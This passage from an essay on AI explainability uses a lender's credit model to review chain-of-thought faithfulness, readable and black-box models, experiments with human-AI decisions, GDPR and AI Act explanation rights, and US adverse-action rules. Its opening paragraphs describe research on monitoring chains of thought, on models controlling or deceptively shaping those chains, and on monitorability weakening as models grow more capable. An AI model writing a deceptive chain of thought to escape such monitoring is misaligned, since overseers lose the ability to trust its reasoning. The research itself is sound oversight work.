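The case for reading a model's reasons from its chain of thought is strongest when the model needs the chain to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful under that condition, and Jia and Mu's results on hard tasks point the same way. The lender's model probably can't reconcile two years of bank transactions without writing down intermediate totals, which a loan officer can check. But it can notice a postcode without writing anything down, and the influences that most concern an auditor may be of this simple kind.

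A model's chain of thought is also better evidence of its reasons if the model can't easily control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found little such control in leading models and treated this as reassuring, because a model that can't deliberately shape its chain of thought will struggle to write a deceptive one.

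The benefit varies even when these conditions look favourable. Gema and colleagues used two models as monitors to look for answers that followed a user's preference. Reading the chain of thought as well as the rest of the transcript helped the older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the preference came from. It detectably helped the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message.

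Both conditions may also be weakening. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) reports OpenAI's research on how well models perform without a chain and how well they can control one. Models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, can do more without writing their steps down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. These measures are imperfect proxies, but together they suggest that chains will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. A lender that relied on chains would have to repeat the hint test whenever it changed models, using the influences it worries about, such as a postcode or a manager's note.

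## Do people understand models better, and decide better, when given explanations?

The lender could avoid asking whether its explanations are faithful by using a model its staff can read directly. But even an accurate account of a model is useful only if it helps someone. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by showing people models and explanations and measuring what they do with them.

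### Three ways a model can be readable

People often call a model readable because of its type, such as a decision tree or a linear formula. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that "readable" can refer to, each of which has limits. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' three levels of transparency largely follow this division.

The lender's two-feature formula is simulatable, meaning that a person can work through it, only because it is small. A linear formula with thousands of features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

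In a decomposable model, each part makes sense by itself. This works only if the reader understands the features, and even then a weight can mislead. Lipton points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those features attributes their higher risk to the vaccine.

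Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model reaches a single best solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. The proof may reassure a developer who has to retrain the model on new data, but it wouldn't help a loan officer understand a particular score.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient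 who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home without that treatment.

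According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers found this flaw in the rules and inferred that the neural network must have learned it too. Adadi and Berrada's survey instead says that testing revealed it in the network. The researchers knew how to correct the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

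Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of these patients to train a more flexible model that was still readable. It adds up one curve for each feature and one heat map for each of a few pairs of features. The lender's formula has the same structure, with one term for debt, one for missed payments and one for the pair. The new model also associated asthma with lower risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw that term. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains both.

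This model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. With 56 terms, it is too big for a person to simulate, but a doctor can inspect it term by term. How well this inspection works depends on what the doctor already knows. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a false pattern in an unfamiliar blood test might go unnoticed.

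### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or debt. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

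Her second argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the box. For example, the rule "refuse if debt is high" reproduces all the decisions of the lender's formula, so by Rudin's reasoning the lender should use the rule instead.

She also worries about how people use complicated models. COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending with a secret formula, needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks enter 1% of the items wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake (about 73% if the mistakes are independent). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and some may not know they need to. They could see the omission if the formula were public.

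Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data that ProPublica used, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

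λ is how much accuracy the developer will give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule prevents at least one error per 100 cases. The search is hard in general because there are so many possible rule lists, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing time and specialist knowledge to build, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She replies that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra effort. The harder obstacle is commercial, because a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black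 box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, where the pneumonia results support it. The lower accuracy of Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree suggests that it is weaker for text and images. Rudin thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but she bases this on her own projects.

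Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton described a case in which linear models came close to a neural network's performance only with heavily engineered features, which made them less decomposable. He also warned that using transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. The pneumonia researchers accepted such a trade-off when they gave up the more accurate network. A lender whose language model reads bank statements and employers' letters might avoid choosing between accuracy and transparency by having the model extract only the debt and payment record, which staff can check, and then applying the formula to that record.

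### What people want from an explanation

Rudin's argument is about whether an explanation of a model is true, but people also judge explanations by whether they answer the question they had in mind. Adadi and Berrada draw on Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), for their points that people explain by comparison, select a few causes and adapt to their listener. Miller also says that the selection is often biased and that people care more about causes than about probabilities.

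The right answer can depend on the comparison. If the refused applicant asks why she didn't get the loan, the answer is her debt. If she asks why she scored 20 when another applicant with high debt scored 50, the answer is her missed payment. *Explainable AI* (2017) notes that such questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why?", because the explainer only needs to know what differs between the two cases. The lender can't tell from a refusal which comparison the applicant means, which is one reason *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends tools that let people ask further questions.

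An explanation that suits people's habits may still leave them with false beliefs or bad decisions. Experiments therefore need to distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ratings of understanding, trust or satisfaction | A loan officer says the reasons are clear |
| Predicting the model | Guesses about its output for new cases | She guesses which applicants it will refuse |
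| Deciding well | The accuracy of people's own final decisions | She approves people who go on to repay |

Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) named the three levels of testing that Adadi and Berrada's survey describes: application-grounded (experts doing real work), human-grounded (people doing simplified tasks) and functionally-grounded (a formal measure alone). *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of a diagnostic aid, which is best tested by having doctors make diagnoses with it and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. If a lender claims that explanations improve its loan officers' decisions, counting the rules in each explanation won't support the claim.

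Most evidence that explanations make people feel better informed provides little information about their decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

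*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a readable model better than an opaque one. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some used a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others a version with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

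The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed what price it would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

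The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the clear model corrected its errors as well as the others did. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between clear and opaque models essentially disappeared. A lender could do both by having its officers record their own judgment before they see the score and by flagging unusual files.

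People's stated confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than in the opaque eight-feature one, yet they deviated from both models' predictions by the same amount. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly between the models.

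Readability did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's weights. They had time to look for a flaw, while the participants had to price one apartment after another. The study also tested only laypeople using a single linear model, so results might differ for experts or other kinds of model.

### Explanations and joint decisions

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it compared, the AI was more accurate alone than with a person making the final decision, so anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, to test whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

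They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law-school entrance exam. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The results for the beer reviews were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
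|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% |
| People alone | 82% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the words behind the answer highlighted | 88% |

Working with the AI helped, but adding an explanation made only a one-point difference, which was not statistically significant. Explanations showed no significant benefit in the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. If an explanation persuades a loan officer to accept one more correct recommendation and one more incorrect one, her number of correct decisions stays the same.

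Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy either. But on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw a version of these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

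Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In the same researchers' test with bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

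Those experiments mostly predate the widespread use of generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse newer studies, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That is a reason to test explanations from newer models, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains, because the experiments differed in other ways and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

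### Trials with doctors

Doctors can check an explanation against their own knowledge, which crowdworkers often can't do. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

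Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those with step-by-step reasoning.

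Part of the gain from reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that controlled for this, but another analysis, restricted to cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant effect.

Other medical trials have found smaller gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, then to 88.5% when they also saw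 a map of the areas that influenced it, but the second rise was not statistically significant.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Some explanations reduced trust when the advice was wrong, which is desirable. A trial that includes only correct advice can't detect this, and *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its design has this limitation.

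### Which tasks and audiences benefit

Explanations seem most useful when they tell people something they didn't know and can check. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on text and found that explanations reliably helped people spot deception. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what people could already see. A loan officer would likewise learn little from the word "debt" next to a debt figure she had just read, but more from a note that the figure conflicts with the applicant's bank statement.

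Explanations may also help people apply a standard they would otherwise overlook. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 48 people on invented parole cases and reports fairer decisions when the AI's recommendations came with explanations based on definitions of fairness. The sample is small, and the participants were not parole officers.

Making an explanation more convincing doesn't make it more useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. In a much smaller study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before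 and after reading its explanation.

Developers benefit most clearly, as in the pneumonia project, because they can examine a model at length and change it. Doctors sometimes benefit, particularly from written reasoning they can compare with the case. Laypeople can learn to predict a simple model's outputs, but in most of these experiments explanations didn't help them notice its errors.

Unlike a refused applicant, nearly all these participants were making decisions with a model's help. The closest evidence comes from one of the imaging studies, in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that score parts of the input. To test more than satisfaction, the lender could give people an invented refusal and different versions of the letter, then ask which single change would get them the loan.

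## What must a person be told by law?

The voluntary European guidelines let developers rely on records and audits when nobody can explain an output. Enforceable laws cover fewer decisions but are stricter about explanations. The EU's highest court and the American regulator of consumer lending have both rejected a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons.

### The dispute over the GDPR

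The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The dispute is mainly about three of its provisions:

- **Article 22** gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person put their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.
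- **Article 15(1)(h)** entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and to information about its significance and likely consequences.
- **Recital 71** mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Recitals come before the articles of an EU law and set out the reasons for it.

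Only the recital uses the word "explanation". In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this isn't enough to create a right. They also distinguished between explaining a system and explaining a particular decision. A lender can describe at any time how its scoring system works in general, but it can normally explain why it refused a particular applicant only after the refusal.

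Wachter and colleagues found no binding duty to give the second kind of explanation. Article 22 lists the safeguards that a person must have, and an explanation isn't one of them. It appears only in a recital, which EU courts can use to interpret unclear rules but which isn't a rule itself. The omission from the article also looked deliberate. In 2013 a European Parliament report proposed a right to explanation in the binding article, in 2014 the Council proposed to put it in the recital instead, and the final text followed the Council. Articles 13 and 14 do require organisations to describe the logic of automated decisions, but around the time they collect the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 has the same wording, and Wachter and colleagues read it as a limited "right to be informed" about the system.

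Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision of the GDPR is called a "right to explanation" but denied that the right is illusory. They based it on the "meaningful information" that Articles 13 to 15 require. If that phrase covers only the system, a lender could send every refused applicant the same leaflet saying that it considers debt and payment history. If it also covers the result, the lender has to tell each applicant why it refused her.

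### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her too great a risk.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order and argued that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that she couldn't understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score. That ruling became final, and CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city decided that D&B had already done enough, although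 D&B had told her nothing more.

CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what D&B owed her. Its expert thought she needed at least four things:

- the data about her that D&B had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. This was reasonable because D&B might have been explaining a calculation that had nothing to do with the refusal. The score it had disclosed indicated that she had very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

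The Vienna court sent the CJEU six questions. It asked how detailed the information must be, whether it must enable CK to contest the decision effectively, and whether she must be able to verify that it is true. It also asked what happens when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could deny access in such cases as a general rule.

In an earlier case, SCHUFA (December 2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A scoring company therefore can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that its customer sent the refusal.

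### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The court first compared translations of the word "meaningful" in Article 15(1)(h). The Dutch version suggests useful information, the Romanian relevant and the Spanish important, and the judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the information's purpose, since people can't fully use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them. The judges concluded that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

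So Selbst and Powles were right on the main question. The ruling doesn't contradict Wachter and colleagues' point about recitals, because the judges used Recital 71 to interpret an article. Wachter and colleagues had also accepted that later rulings might establish a right to explanation, although they were thinking of the safeguards in Article 22.

The Court held that D&B could not meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A lender that sent an applicant all the weights of its neural network would be transparent but would still break the law. The judges also held that complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used and how.

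The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They left the choice of method to that court.

The judges gave CK less help with verifying the explanation. She can check her personal data under the general right of access, including the credit profile D&B actually used. D&B must also explain why that profile differed from the score it told her about. But the judges did not hold that she must receive the formula or the comparison scores on the expert's list. The explanation must cover what D&B "actually applied", so a false one is unlawful, but CK may have no way to discover that it is false.

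### Trade secrets

The GDPR protects trade secrets, but a company can't cite them to refuse all information. If D&B believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

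This means that a data protection authority might see the formula behind a lender's secret scorecard even if the applicant never does. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, so the lender would not be revealing its method to competitors. They could also compare the formula with the explanation in the applicant's letter.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The right in CK's case covers decisions that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer reads the score, considers the file and then refuses the loan, the right may not apply. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is meant for such cases too. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring. Someone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation that used the system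 for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so the GDPR remains the main route for a fully automated refusal.

A lender that buys its model can explain only what it knows about the model. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. Where applicable, the instructions must include information that helps the lender explain an output. A supplier whose network nobody can explain might argue that it has no such information to include. Article 13 gives applicants no right to the instructions.

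In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their national authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the old and new dates.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for credit scoring and other uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
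| Article 13, for AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 kept its date because it is in a different chapter of the Act. It is doubtful that anyone can use it yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts the operators of high-risk systems already on the market before those rules apply, including every credit-scoring system in use today, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 therefore probably can't rely on Article 86, although the text doesn't settle the point.

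A lender that keeps its present model without significant design changes could stay exempt from these duties indefinitely, even after the postponement ends. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the earlier cut-off for older systems, 2 August 2026, but the amended regulation takes precedence.

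### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for denying credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), lenders must give the specific, principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders call the letter that gives these reasons an adverse action notice.

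The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, has issued guidance on how they apply to AI. Its 2022 circular, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2022), stated that a lender can't excuse itself by calling its technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) covers the sample forms on which lenders tick common reasons for refusal. A lender can't rely on the listed reasons if none of them accurately describes why the model rejected the applicant.

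Since then the guidance has changed more than the duty. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) records that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 without questioning their content. The statute and Regulation B stayed in place. The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the statement of reasons. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that a May 2026 circular confirms the duty for machine-learning models.

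A refused applicant is therefore still entitled to specific reasons. But the CFPB's April changes also removed the provisions that supported claims based on unequal outcomes, so a Southside applicant who wanted to challenge the gap in approval rates between the districts would have less to rely on.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). They must also show refused customers all the data the AI used and give them a way to correct mistakes.

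### The letter to the refused applicant

Here is what the lender might write under each law to the applicant with high debt and a missed payment, if it used its two-feature formula and Article 86 applied:

| Law | Draft reasons | What she still couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the computer decided alone | "We used two facts about you: high debt and a missed payment. Each lowers your score, and together they lower it further. You scored 20, and a loan needs 60. With low debt you would have scored 70 and received the loan. With only the missed payment cleared, you would have scored 50, and we would still have refused." | Whether the lender really used this calculation |
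| AI Act, if a loan officer decided | "Our scoring system gave you 20, and we look for at least 60. A loan officer considered the score and your file, and refused the loan mainly because of your high debt." | Whether the officer considered anything except the score |
| US Regulation B | "Principal reasons: high debt and a missed payment." | Which problem decided the outcome, and whether fixing one would be enough |

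All three letters are accurate, but the American one could lead her to clear the missed payment and be refused again. The American test requires the lender to state the factors behind the refusal but not the change that would have led to a loan, though the lender could add that voluntarily.

If the credit bureau had recorded her debt wrongly, every draft would repeat the mistake, but she could notice it from any of them. In the EU she could then ask for the data and have it corrected, and from January she could do the same with a bank in Colorado. Elsewhere in the United States, her rights may depend on how the lender obtained the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower refused because of her rental history.

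The letters would be harder to write if the lender used its neural network, because explanation methods can disagree about the reasons. European law requires the lender to give the principles "actually applied", and American law requires the factors "actually considered or scored", so an unfaithful explanation is a breach under both. Neither the CJEU's ruling nor the wording of the American test specifies which explanation method a lender should use or how much error is acceptable.

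Rerunning her application would test the counterfactual in the GDPR letter, but she can't do that herself. In the EU she can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the lender. Liput advises American lenders to document how they turn a model's output into the reasons they send, so that fair-lending reviewers can check them independently.

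## Should explicability be a principle of AI ethics at all?

A duty to explain some decisions doesn't by itself justify a principle for AI. American lenders, for example, must give refused applicants reasons whether a person or a model made the decision. Most critics of explicability as a fifth principle accept that explanations are often useful. They object to making it a general demand on AI, or to ranking it beside the four principles of medical ethics.

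### A requirement on decisions or on machines?

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives three arguments against requiring AI to be explicable. Robbins takes the purpose of the requirement to be "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. On his reading, a person must be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's recommendation, so they need to know which considerations led to that particular output. General information about the training data wouldn't be enough.

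His first argument runs like this:

1. People owe reasons for decisions that can harm others, but not for everything they do.
2. The possible harm comes from the decision, whoever or whatever makes it.
3. So the requirement to give reasons belongs to decisions, not to AI systems.

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the action, not on who or what performs it. He would demand an explanation if his daughter hit her brother but not if she suddenly started dancing, and the first case doesn't imply that all children must be explicable. Many versions of the principle already reflect this by covering only decisions that significantly affect people. AI4People's recommendation, for instance, was about "socially significant decisions". Once someone specifies which decisions those are, Robbins argues, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

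This seems right about where the duty comes from, but an organisation has to choose its decision-maker before it has any decisions to explain. If a lender must give reasons for refusing loans, it needs to know whether a model can provide them before installing it. Robbins concludes that machine learning should never be used for decisions that require an explanation, which should be left to people or to programs with hand-written rules. This is also a rule about AI, and it is stricter than AI4People's.

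The second argument is that many uses of AI carry little risk of harm, and a general demand for explanations would force developers to give up their most powerful methods even for those uses. A program that plays Go can't hurt anyone with a bad move. A bank's fraud detector locks a card only until the customer confirms the payment. Another algorithm detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. According to Robbins, it is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he argues, the caller is no worse off than without it.

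That last claim depends on operators' behavior. In a footnote, Robbins reports a colleague's worry that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the algorithm detects one. He also admits that it would be very hard to establish that an algorithm can't cause harm.

Robbins considers a program that classifies skin moles low-risk because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but a patient whose cancer it misses may go home untreated. The program also performs poorly on dark skin. Robbins treats this as a failure of accuracy unrelated to explicability, and an audit of results could detect it without any explanation of the program's classifications. But someone has to carry out that audit before calling the program low-risk. His argument shows that the principle needs a threshold, but not who should set it or on what evidence.

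### Does explaining a model make it redundant?

Robbins compares his third argument to the trap in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*:

1. An explanation gives someone control over a decision only if she can judge whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
2. To judge this, she must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If she knows this, a programmer can write those considerations into a conventional program.
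4. So machine learning is redundant wherever a decision requires an explanation.

Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mainly dark-skinned neighbourhood. A reviewer would reject that explanation, but she might accept a loan decision based on low debt and a high income relative to rent. Robbins argues that if she can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones, the lender could simply program the acceptable ones.

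The second premise is too strong. The reviewer can reject the first explanation knowing only that race and height are unacceptable, without a complete list of everything a lender may consider.

The third premise fails even if she has such a list, because the list doesn't include weights. Suppose everyone agrees that debt and missed payments are the only acceptable considerations. Both of these formulas use only those two, with a score of 60 needed for a loan:

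| Applicant | 80 − 30D − 10M − 20DM | 80 − 10D − 30M − 20DM |
|---|---|---|
| High debt only | 50, refusal | 70, loan |
| Missed payment only | 70, loan | 50, refusal |

The lender can't choose between them from its list alone, but it can use past loans to find out which problem better predicts default. Fitting the numbers to those records is machine learning, and the result can still be a formula that anyone can read. Robbins compares hand-written rules with deep networks but leaves out models that are both learned and readable, such as Rudin's three rules for predicting reoffending.

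The pneumonia project's asthma rule is another counterexample. Asthma belongs on any list of considerations relevant to pneumonia, but the model wrongly treated it as lowering a patient's risk. The researchers recognised the mistake when they saw the rule, and they couldn't have found it by comparing the model's inputs with such a list.

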